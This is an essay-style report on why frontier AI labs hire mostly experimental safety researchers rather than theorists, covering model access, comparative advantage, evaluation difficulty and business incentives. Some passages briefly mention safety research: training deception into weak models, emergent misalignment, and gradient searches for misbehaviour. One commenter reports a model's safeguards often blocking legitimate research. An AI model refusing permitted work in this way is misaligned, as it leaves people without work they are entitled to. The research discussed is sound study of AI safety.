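The labs disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from current systems. OpenAI based its 2025 argument on learning from them, but warned that the lessons are not definitive. Google DeepMind's team expects that many of the lessons will not carry over to future systems. Anthropic treats the question as open, and said in 2023 that it would not want to assume that future problems will have the same solutions as present ones.

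The three labs also plan differently. OpenAI prefers small steps to working backwards from "hypothetical end states", and Anthropic is not very attached to its plans. Google DeepMind's safety team wants its projects to contribute to one overall approach, which it sets out in long technical roadmaps. A theorist might fit more easily into that kind of plan, because it can include problems that don't need to be solved this year.

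The labs also differ somewhat in what they want experiments for. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, OpenAI says that studying safety empirically can help the world decide whether the field should slow down. Anthropic similarly wanted to be able to convince others if alignment turned out to be unsolvable. Farquhar and Shah say that their team prefers producing knowledge to advocacy, and would rather find out when a training method is risky than build a demonstration of it going wrong. An experiment on a real model is probably more persuasive to governments and the public than a theorem about an ideal one, but its advantage is less clear when the goal is to settle a technical question.

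Despite these differences, all three labs look for people who can work with models. Belief in continuous progress can't be the whole explanation, since Google DeepMind hires engineers while doubting that much of today's work will generalise. If anything, its doubts should make theory more attractive. Shah's reason is a better candidate for a common cause, because he and Amodei both distrust reasoning about AI by people without practical experience of it. That would count against a mathematician only if they had never trained a network.

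The labs also tend to write about "theory" as if it were one thing, but their criticisms are mostly of attempts to use general principles to predict how future systems will behave. These criticisms apply much less to complexity theory or the mathematics of trained networks.

### How far to trust these accounts

Companies have reasons to publish arguments like these besides explaining themselves. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in its 2025 account. OpenAI had said that it was cautious with GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019, because it expected AGI to be a sudden leap. Brundage, who was closely involved in the discussions about the release, wrote on X that none of the caution depended on that expectation, and that OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned, Nolan reports. If he is right,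 OpenAI was practising iterative deployment before the change of mind that supposedly led to it.

A MIRI author suspects that OpenAI keeps making decisions its earlier views would have condemned, and so needs to have changed its mind about something. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is primarily a business decision at OpenAI, as it is everywhere else, and that its current safety benefits are "essentially a coincidence". Outsiders have raised similar doubts about Anthropic. Quartz described Amodei's 2026 essay as partly a "positioning statement" that presents his company as the one that voices its worries publicly.

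Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models also justifies building them. The claim could still be correct despite being self-serving, but it may not be what caused the hiring. Anthropic's founding team included people who had worked out scaling laws in 2019 and led the training of GPT-3. They were already experimenters when they started the company, and might have hired others like themselves without any general view about theoretical research.

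Promises about resources are not a reliable guide either. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of superintelligent AI. Nolan reports that half a dozen sources familiar with the team told Fortune the company never delivered that computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

Admissions that go against a company's interests deserve more trust. Farquhar and Shah had little to gain by telling applicants that their team had been late to useful work. Pachocki wrote that no lab, his own included, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But neither admission was about why the labs employ so few theorists.

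## Access to models and compute

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about how much they can learn from today's models, but they all own the newest models and have the chips to run them. An experimenter who joins a lab can use both, while a theorist may get little research benefit that a university would not provide. So a lab with limited places for safety researchers has reason to give them to the people who gain most from working there, even if it thinks highly of theory.

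Frontier access is the ability to inspect, modify and train the newest models, including unreleased ones, with enough compute (processing power) to do so. How much this access explains the labs' hiring pattern depends on what researchers cannot get outside the labs.

### What a public interface leaves out

Most outsiders reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model text and receive its replies. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published research and interviews with AI researchers to identify what further access they needed. Many tests of what a model can do required only an API, because they measured behaviour. Interpretability was among the fields that needed the most access, because its researchers often have to read and change a model's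 internals.

A model's internals consist of its weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. A researcher with access to the activations can look for an internal sign that the model is lying, then alter that sign and see whether the answer changes. Access to the weights also lets a researcher compute gradients, which show how small changes would raise or lower a chosen score, and use them to search systematically for ways to make the model misbehave.

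An API user has to guess at prompts instead, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses. Even partial access helps. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment before it picks one, and an evaluator who can see those probabilities estimates the model's behaviour more accurately than one who only counts replies.

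Lab researchers can also train models. The experiments on emergent misalignment required this, because researchers had to train each model to behave badly in one way before they could see what else changed. Some companies sell limited fine-tuning through their APIs, but a lab's own staff can also choose what the training rewards, compare versions of a model from different stages of training, and study a family of models that differ only in size.

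Staff can use new models before customers can. They may also have "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If a released model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is capable of helping.

Another advantage is knowing how a model was made. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that without this knowledge they often could not explain their results. Anthropic gives the example of a model that role-plays a deceptive AI. The model might be repeating a passage from its training text almost word for word, or deception might have become part of how it understands AI assistants in general. To tell which, researchers try to trace the output back to the training data, which outsiders usually don't have. Records of a model's development also help auditors design better-targeted tests, according to *Black-Box Access is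 Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). Only the companies have logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and full internal test results, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) points out.

Compute remains scarce even when a model is free. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that repeating its training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An outsider can therefore study the finished network but can't rerun its training with one thing changed.

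Irving, Christiano and Amodei did not need access to models or compute to prove their theorem about debate, nor did Demski and Garrabrant need it for their work on the five-and-ten problem. But snapshots from training and model families would be especially useful to researchers studying the mathematics of trained networks.

### Anthropic's case for large models

In its 2023 essay on safety, Anthropic accepted that a belief in experiments does not by itself imply a need for the largest models. One can imagine a world in which small ones are enough. It gave four reasons for thinking that they are not:

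- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level, and it is hard to make progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training by applying written principles.
- Researchers care most about future models, so they need to know how safety methods and a model's own properties change as models grow.
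- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only large models could provide it.

Anthropic added in a footnote that API access was not enough for work on interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so it had to develop AI systems itself.

The second reason is now a much weaker argument for working inside a lab. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after the essay appeared, and it scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download in April 2026, scores about 152. If debate needs a model that was large by 2023 standards, outsiders now have access to several. The other three reasons have weakened less because they concern the newest models or how methods change with model size.

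Anthropic was founded partly to study frontier models, but it also thought that some important experiments did not need them. It planned to train properties such as deception into models too weak to do harm, so that it could study those properties safely. It had already found interpretable mechanisms in small language models.

All four reasons are about where to do experiments, and none of them counts against theory. Anthropic acknowledged that building powerful models in order to study them may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. This drawback slightly favours theory, since a mathematician can prove a theorem about debate without building anything.

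The idea still had influence at Anthropic a year and a half later. *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the leader of a safety research group there, lists a shortage of compute, a failed training run and a missed technical breakthrough as ways the company could lose most of its chance to contribute. It calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the period before AI reaches roughly human level, subject to safety constraints. The essay gives a personal view, and its author expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. But someone who thinks this way will want to hire people who can use the company's access to frontier models.

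### A worked example of comparative advantage

Economists would describe the labs' position using the idea of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less of other things to produce it than others do, even if it isn't the best at producing it. Suppose researchers inside and outside a lab can spend a year on either experiments or theory, with the following made-up results.

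| | Experiments in a year | Theory in a year | Experiments given up per unit of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researcher | 10 units | 3 units | 3.3 |
| Outside researcher | 2 units | 3 units | 0.67 |

Suppose a lab researcher and an outside researcher can each produce three units of theory in a given period, but if they run experiments instead, the lab researcher produces ten units and the outsider two. If the lab researcher does the theory and the outsider runs the experiments, together they produce three units of theory and two of experiments. If they swap, they produce the same amount of theory and ten units of experiments. The lab should therefore specialise in experiments.

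The lab should hire empirical researchers even if it could attract better theorists. With a theorist who produced six units a year, it would still give up 1.7 units of experiments for each unit of theory. The lab researcher is five times as productive as the outsider at experiments, so the lab would need someone more than five times as productive as the outsider at theory to gain the comparative advantage there.

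In the example, every experimenter is equally productive, however many the lab already has. In practice, experimenters share a limited supply of chips, while theorists use hardly any. If the lab had so many experimenters that one more would add only two units a year, it would give up 0.67 units of experiments for each unit of theory, the same as outside the lab. It might then do well to hire a few theorists. But MATS's interviewees described a backlog of experiments, which suggests that the labs had not reached that point in 2024.

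It also treats the two kinds of work as separate. A theorist who works near experimenters might save them from running useless experiments, or learn which assumptions fail in real networks. These benefits would make theory done inside a lab more valuable, but they are hard to quantify.

Farquhar and Shah of Google DeepMind's safety team similarly tell applicants that access to frontier models, information about how they were produced, and substantial compute allows research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab. They also say that the team often has ideas for projects that would gain little from being done at one, so "it can just be better to do them externally". Team members who value outside research can advise on it.

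That is close to the advice one would draw from the example. But Farquhar and Shah were discussing advice for outside researchers and did not mention theory. An external project could just as easily be an experiment on a small model.

Another reason they give for joining is that much of their recent work plausibly would not have happened without them. By the same standard, a lab deciding whether to leave theory to outsiders would have to ask whether any outsiders will do it.

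### Does anyone outside do the theory?

The gain in the example depends on both researchers working. If nobody pays the outsider and the lab specialises in experiments, the result is ten units of experiments and no theory. It then doesn't matter that the outsider would give up few experiments to do theory, and the lab has to decide whether three units of theory are worth more than ten of experiments. So comparative advantage can justify the labs' hiring only if universities, governments or philanthropists fund theorists.

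Access to models and compute can help explain the hiring even if nobody outside the labs is paying for theory. A manager may fill each post with the person who will get the most out of the lab's models, without checking whether theory is funded elsewhere. Applicants may also self-select, because access to unreleased models is a good reason for an interpretability researcher to leave a university and a much weaker one for a complexity theorist.

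Researchers outside the labs mostly don't favour theory, even though their disadvantage is smallest there, which suggests that access isn't the main influence. In a rough 2025 staff count, the three labs employed only about a seventh of the field's technical safety researchers, yet theorists were a small minority of the whole field. Technical teams in general, not only those at labs, told MATS that they preferred Iterators. Something other than frontier access must be drawing outside organisations towards experiments, and it could be affecting the labs as well.

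The labs also neglect some experiments for which their access is best. Only they can see how millions of people use their products, but this exclusive access evidently doesn't guarantee that they will publish research on the subject. Strauss and colleagues searched papers by five large AI companies, including the three labs, and found that only 4% dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical or financial uses and core business liabilities. The share at six American universities was 6%, although academics had far less of the relevant data. Keyword searches are crude, however, and companies may keep such findings to themselves.

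### How much access outsiders have

Labs do give some outsiders access to their models. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a programme that has made Claude available to selected safety researchers since 2022, before the model was on sale. Outside organisations also test new models for dangerous abilities, and some now get more access than ordinary customers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards.

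Outside evaluators still have limited access to models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals, written reasoning or even basic documentation of how developers trained a model. Charnock and colleagues found some improvement, as recent evaluators could read a model's reasoning and had more time to work. But the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

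A week is long enough to run existing tests but too short to invent many new ones. Alignment research often requires returning to the same model for months, which is why Bucknall and Trager wanted companies to keep old versions available. Limited access had already led researchers to drop some projects, including ones on behaviour that only the most capable systems show.

Companies have reasons to limit access. An outsider who sees a model's output probabilities can work out details of its design, which a competitor might want, and a helpful-only model could assist an attacker. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks, for example by letting researchers run analyses on company servers without handing over the weights. Some techniques keep both the model and the research private, but they will probably have to become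 more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large computations.

Without needing permission, anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, read its activations, retrain it and keep the same version for as long as they like. For interpretability, this is better than API access to a stronger model.

The best open-weight models lag the best closed models by only a few months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six under a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than that of the closed model it was catching up with. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the open models had not been catching up.

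Epoch AI thinks its method may understate how far open-weight models lag. These models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. The comparison also leaves out models that labs have not released. The gap is often wider on particular skills. According to Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months on a furniture-assembly test of visual reasoning in September 2026 and by six to seven months on cyber tasks in October. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten in earlier tests.

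A lag of several months seriously handicaps anyone trying to warn about the next model before its release. It matters much less to someone studying how training shapes a model's values, unless what they want to study first appeared in the last few months. Open models also differ from the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and a result about one company's training may not hold for another's. Even so, outsiders evidently find plenty to research. Strauss and colleagues counted 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from the six universities between January 2020 and March 2025, against 383 from the five companies.

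In the invented example, if better access raised the outsider's output of experiments from two units a year to six, the outsider would give up two units of experiments for each unit of theory, instead of 0.67. The lab would still give up more, at 3.3 units, so it should still specialise in experiments, but the benefit of specialising would be smaller. Better access also gives outside researchers more reason to choose experiments over theory, which may be part of why so many of them do.

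### When theorists need models too

So far, theoretical work has seemed to need almost no access to models. This may change if theorists start relying on AI systems to find and check proofs. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, argues that outside organisations should have the same models as lab employees, and lists theoretical alignment groups among those who would benefit. These groups would want the models as assistants rather than as objects of study. A commenter pointed out that these are different needs. Someone studying a model wants to inspect and retrain it, while someone using it as an assistant mainly wants the strongest one available.

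According to the post, outsiders could not buy access to the labs' most powerful internal models at the end of June. The author expected models of that strength to reach the public within weeks, but thought it plausible that later generations would not. Price, usage limits and safeguards could also limit outsiders' access. The author doubted that safeguards would be much of an obstacle, but several commenters said they already were. One commenter, whose strategy and conceptual research at the non-profit Forethought involved no experiments on models, reported that Anthropic's Fable model blocked this work fairly often.

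Even a short delay in access could become a serious disadvantage if AI progress accelerates. The post takes a forecast from the AI Futures model in which the best internal system of February 2029 makes software research 84 times as fast, while a system three months older makes it only nine times as fast. The author warns that these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders, whose work would gain less from AI than software research does. The figures are also guesses about a period more than two years away.

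A large gap like this would give labs a new advantage in theory. It would not necessarily lead them to hire theorists, because the same systems would speed up their experiments. If an internal model made a lab researcher nine times as productive at both, the researcher could produce 90 units of experiments or 27 of theory in a year, and each unit of theory would still mean giving up 3.3 units of experiments. The balance would shift towards theory only if AI helped with proofs much more than with experiments, or if labs ran short of chips for experiments before they ran short of AI systems to do mathematics.

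## Judging slow theoretical work inside a company

A lab that wanted theorists would still have to choose between candidates, decide which projects to support and later decide whom to promote. Managers make the same decisions about experimentalists, but usually with more evidence, because people outside a project find it harder to tell whether theoretical work is going well.

Organisations without frontier models also prefer experimenters. Access to models can't explain that preference, but the difficulty of judging theoretical work could. yams and colleagues found that funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. A funder can compare a proposal in an established direction with earlier work of the same kind, but has little to compare a new agenda with.

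### Choosing whom to hire

yams and colleagues thought strong Iterators were fairly easy to recognise. If two postdocs have spent the same time in academia, the better Iterator is the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality. If two candidates get the same score on CodeSignal, a programming test, the better one is whoever finished sooner. Most Iterators have also proved themselves in another field before they reach AI safety, often as productive engineers.

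There is no comparable test for Connectors. A few interviewees thought that a measure of general intelligence would be enough, or that programming scores would predict how well someone reasons about AI safety, but most did not. The most widely supported method was to have several experts in the field talk with the candidate at length, usually over weeks. Often nobody noticed a Connector's potential until the person was already contributing to the field, or at least regularly talking to people in it.

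A mathematician who applied to a lab would usually have published proofs. These are good evidence of technical ability, but much weaker evidence that the person will choose useful problems in alignment. The weeks of conversation are supposed to help the lab judge that.

Those conversations take up the time of scarce senior researchers. In its 2025 interviews, MATS found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references counted for little, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Relying on personal knowledge of candidates probably hurts theorists more than experimentalists. If a lab employs hardly any theorists, few of its staff will have worked with one or know whose opinion of a theorist to trust.

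Some organisations suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates as longer placements but would produce less research. In four weeks, an experimentalist can run a small experiment and write it up, while a theorist might spend that time discovering that a promising definition does not work, and only another theorist could tell whether the time was well spent.

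Experimentalists are also hard to judge. Employers told MATS that even three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. MATS describes "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects sensibly, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. But an experimentalist with mediocre taste can still run experiments chosen by a senior colleague. A theorist with mediocre taste could prove lemmas for someone else's theoretical research programme, but only at a lab that already has one.

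### Approving a project

An experimentalist can often try a project on a small model before asking for more compute. The manager sees early results and can stop the project if they are disappointing. A theorist is more likely to offer a problem, perhaps a partial result, and a reason to think the rest is tractable. If there is still no proof after six months, the statement may be false, the definitions may be wrong, or the work may need another year. A manager who is not a specialist will struggle to tell which.

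Expert reviewers sometimes misjudge slow experiments as well. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso recount how the biologist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded him but strongly recommended that he drop that project. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. It took him four years to get strong evidence that the method was feasible, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed.

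People tell this story because the gamble succeeded. The same reviewers may have given the same advice about many projects that failed and were forgotten. Capecchi could also ignore the reviewers until his grant came up for renewal, while a company employee's manager may see the work every week.

### Performance reviews and the multitask model

After hiring a theorist, a manager has to decide what to reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for jobs where the employer can measure only some of the tasks. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics argue that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well.

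In a simple version of the model, the employer pays

pay = β + αx

where β is a fixed salary, x is measured output on one task, and α is the reward for each unit of it. Workers are willing to do a certain amount for the salary alone, and they don't mind how they divide their time between tasks.

Suppose a lab researcher on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week and, at the manager's request, spends 30 of them on experiments and 10 on theory. The lab then adds a bonus for experimental results. Each hour moved from theory to experiments now earns the researcher more money for no extra effort, so the researcher stops doing theory. Raising the salary would not change this, because the researcher receives it either way. The manager can't enforce the ten hours of theory either, having no way to measure whether the researcher is doing them properly.

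Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this form sets α to zero. The employer should then pay a flat salary, even if it could measure the other task well. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's time.

That result relies on the tasks competing for the researcher's effort. If doing more of one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can increase effort on both. This might be true of someone who studies the mathematics of trained networks and uses experiments to test the theory, but it is less likely for someone working on agent foundations. The result also relies on theory being "essential". A lab that thinks theory is useful but can do without it may prefer to keep the bonus and accept losing the theoretical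 work.

An employer can also divide the tasks between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, even if two workers are equally good at everything, one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, along with stronger incentives, and the other should get the rest. The second worker should have few competing duties, since removing other rewarded work encourages effort on the unmeasured task as effectively as paying for that effort.

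In a lab, this would mean a few full-time theorists on flat salaries with no experiments to run. So the multitask model explains well why researchers hired to do both kinds of work would drift towards experiments, but it explains poorly why a lab would employ almost no dedicated theorists. It also doesn't imply that hard-to-measure work should be done outside the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure.

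Labs reward people with promotions, recognition and access to compute as well as money, and the same reasoning should apply to those. How closely labs tie any of them to quick results is much less clear. The MATS interviews covered hiring, not how labs assess existing staff, so they contain little first-hand evidence on review cycles. Managers may make allowances for slow work without outsiders hearing about it. The most relevant material in the interviews is yams and colleagues' advice for MATS's own training programme, where they warn that overemphasising a Connector's short-term output would harm that person's development.

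### How long to wait before a promotion

After two years, an experimentalist up for promotion may have several papers and software that colleagues use every day, while a theorist may have one long proof or a good understanding of why three approaches failed. If the company promotes on this evidence, theorists will learn to choose problems they can finish in two years.

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out what kind of contract would encourage someone to try new approaches instead of repeating familiar ones. Under the best contract, the employer tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for long-term success. People who expect to lose their jobs after a bad first year will stay with methods they know. But if an employer tolerates failure and offers no later reward, employees have little reason to work hard.

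The employer also has to commit in advance to not firing the researcher after a bad year, even though firing may look sensible by then, because a researcher who expects to be fired will not take the risk. Manso considers both job security and timely feedback essential, because people without feedback waste time on unpromising ideas.

Companies can offer such terms. Manso suggests giving managers share options that take a long time to vest and generous payments on dismissal. An AI lab might find it harder to promise such terms credibly, since its priorities can change with the next release. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which would not reassure a theorist. Feedback is also difficult, because a theorist needs colleagues who can tell a slow start from a dead end.

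Azoulay and colleagues studied the effects of this kind of contract on American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years at a time and funds the person instead of a project. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who fail a review receive two more years of funding while they look for other support. A typical NIH grant at the time lasted three years, paid for a specified project and ended if the NIH did not renew it.

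The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants. They excluded 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who had most resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments, and compared how each group's output changed afterwards.

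By this method, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and their output of papers among the most-cited 1% for their year by 97%. HHMI scientists also published roughly a third more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect these extra failures if the scientists were taking bigger risks, and they are harder to explain if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to succeed.

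For a manager, the timing may matter more than the totals. The two groups' output was about the same for the first three years after appointment. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a company that reviewed the scheme after three would have found no benefit and might well have cancelled it. HHMI did eventually judge its scientists on output. About 16% lost their appointments at the first review, where output made no clear difference to the decision. Of those who remained, 28% lost theirs at the second review, where output made a large difference.

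Azoulay and colleagues could not assign scientists to HHMI at random, and they acknowledge that its judges may have been good at spotting people who were ready to try something new. HHMI scientists also had more money and did not publish more papers per dollar. The programme combined long funding with freedom and detailed feedback from eminent scientists, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The results are also not evidence for theory in particular, since these were mostly laboratory scientists. An AI lab could act on them by giving its experimentalists five years, without hiring any mathematicians.

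HHMI could also select people more easily. Its candidates had usually run their own laboratories for some years, and its judges looked for a high-impact paper that a candidate had produced without their former supervisor. Few alignment theorists have a record that outsiders can judge so easily.

### A funder's attempt to judge theory

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, tried hard to evaluate MIRI's agent foundations research. The funder had no products to ship and was not deciding anyone's promotion, but it still found the work "especially difficult to evaluate".

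MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Most of the results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts one could in principle calculate. For example, someone who has seen the first million digits of π but hasn't computed a much later one should think that digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3, even though its value is fixed.

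Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It also consulted four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two advisers read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then spent a day discussing it all.

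Reviewers generally found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One exception was a paper about software that reasons about its own proofs, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

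Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment, partly because so few people were clearly qualified to make one. It also valued having researchers who approached the problem differently, and gave MIRI some credit for its early work explaining the alignment problem. A funder with this kind of doubt can make a smaller grant, but a manager with one post to fill has less room to compromise.

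Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote down his predictions before the reviews and published them afterwards in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). He gave a 60% chance that outside reviewers would find one of the papers middling, a 20% chance that they would find it good, and a 20% chance that they would find it bad. He expected most of them to accept the mathematics but not quite see what problem it was meant to solve. MIRI also thought that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. This belief was convenient for MIRI, but if it was true, the reviews could be only weak evidence of how much progress MIRI had made.

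Two of the papers show why the timing of a review can matter. One gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respected the logical relations between them, so that the probabilities of two claims that could not both be true added up to at most one. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, as in the example of π. Soares agreed with a reviewer that the first was not very impressive and said the same of the second. MIRI was interested in them because the simplest ways of doing each seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to a more general method called logical induction, the fifth result. MIRI had not yet written it up, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it for the funder, and no outside reviewer assessed it.

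Logical induction later changed Open Philanthropy's decision. Open Philanthropy renewed its support earlier than planned, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher gave the work a very positive review. The new grant was $3.75 million over three years, and the yearly amount of $1.25 million was two and a half times the first grant. Open Philanthropy was also less worried by then that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI, though on balance its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research. The influence of one qualified reader is encouraging for theorists who can find one, but it also shows how unstable such judgements can be.

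### Checking a theorem and judging its relevance

A competent reader can check a finished proof exactly, which gives theorists an advantage over most people who do slow work. Mathematics departments hire and promote people whose results take years by asking specialists elsewhere to compare a candidate with others in the same field, and a lab could do the same. The difficulty of judging theoretical work therefore cannot fully explain why labs hire few theorists.

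A mathematics department mainly needs to know whether a candidate's mathematics is good. If a new professor's research disappoints, the department still has someone to teach its courses. A lab that hires a theorist for alignment also needs to know whether the theorems will help make AI systems safe, and a specialist in logic or complexity theory may be unable to judge that.

Open Philanthropy recognised the difference and gave its two groups of reviewers different questions. The outside academics assessed the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning. The technical advisers assessed how much more work of this kind would reduce the risks from AI. Soares said beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. His disagreement with the advisers was about relevance, and he traced most of it to two questions:

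- How hard is it to align a system smarter than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasons?
- How easily can basic research change what kind of powerful AI people build first?

A referee cannot answer either question by reading a proof more carefully. Soares also thought that choosing theoretical problems depended on mathematical intuition, which was very hard to pass on. He hoped that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would eventually make its intuitions easier to judge. A company may not want to wait for a new employee to build such a record.

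The difficulty of a proof can be a misleading measure of its value. In comments that Soares published with his own, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, which most reviewers would think they could have come up with. He took impressive-looking mathematics as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. If he was right, a manager who promoted people for hard theorems would reward the wrong work. But a theorist who had made no progress could make the same argument, and the manager would have no quick way to tell that theorist from one who had found a simple, valuable idea.

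These problems are probably worst for agent foundations. Open Philanthropy found only one suitable outside reviewer for the paper on self-reasoning software. Many academics in complexity theory could judge whether a new theorem about AI debate is original and difficult, though they would still have to guess whether real models will behave enough like the ideal debaters. Theories of trained networks are easier to assess because researchers can compare their predictions with measurements. If labs cared mainly about how easily they could judge the work, we would expect them to avoid agent foundations most and the mathematics of trained networks least.

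Managers have to judge the relevance of experiments too. If much of today's work will not carry over to future systems, as Farquhar and Shah expect, the number of experiments a team completes may be weak evidence of progress on alignment. Still, an experiment on a Gemini model may help Google DeepMind improve or monitor Gemini even if it yields no insight into future AI. A theorem about an agent that resembles no real system is unlikely to have a similar use, so a manager equally unsure about the long-term value of both would have some reason to prefer the experiment.

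## Products, regulation and incidents

People outside a safety team also influence what it works on. Customers want a better product, regulators want reports, and after an accident people want to know what the company has changed. A safety team that depends on the company for its budget will probably hire some people who can meet these demands, which mostly concern existing models.

### Which safety research pays

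Delaney and colleagues, who counted lab papers and found very little on agent foundations, also considered three business reasons for companies to do each kind of safety research. A good reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Regulation can require research, or make it prudent to start before a rule arrives. Some safety research also makes the product more useful. They left out the values of founders and employees because it was unclear how these would affect the choice between research areas, and because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

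All of these incentives favor learning from human feedback. In the basic form, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they found helpful. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique. It makes chatbots less likely to offend users or give advice on committing crimes, but companies benefit most because it makes models much better at working out what a user wants.

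The same category includes AI debate, which companies have much less incentive to study. Debate is not ready for use in products, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods with quicker and more likely benefits. So a lab can have strong commercial reasons to work on human feedback but very few to employ the complexity theorists who prove theorems about debate.

Governments increasingly ask for safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or is inclined to. The results can reassure or alarm the public, and preparing a model for a test can teach its developers how to make models more capable. Delaney and colleagues think companies may want to develop the tests themselves so they can shape them, perhaps by making them look rigorous when they are fairly easy to pass. Whatever its motive, a company needs people who can run the tests.

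Safety by design means looking for alternatives to today's neural networks that would give stronger theoretical reasons to expect safety. Delaney and colleagues found little incentive of any kind for this work. Speculative long-term research gets little public attention. A law can't easily require a foundational discovery, though governments might eventually require safer designs if someone showed that they worked. The resulting systems might also be less capable than competing systems, at least at first.

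### Applying the test to agent foundations

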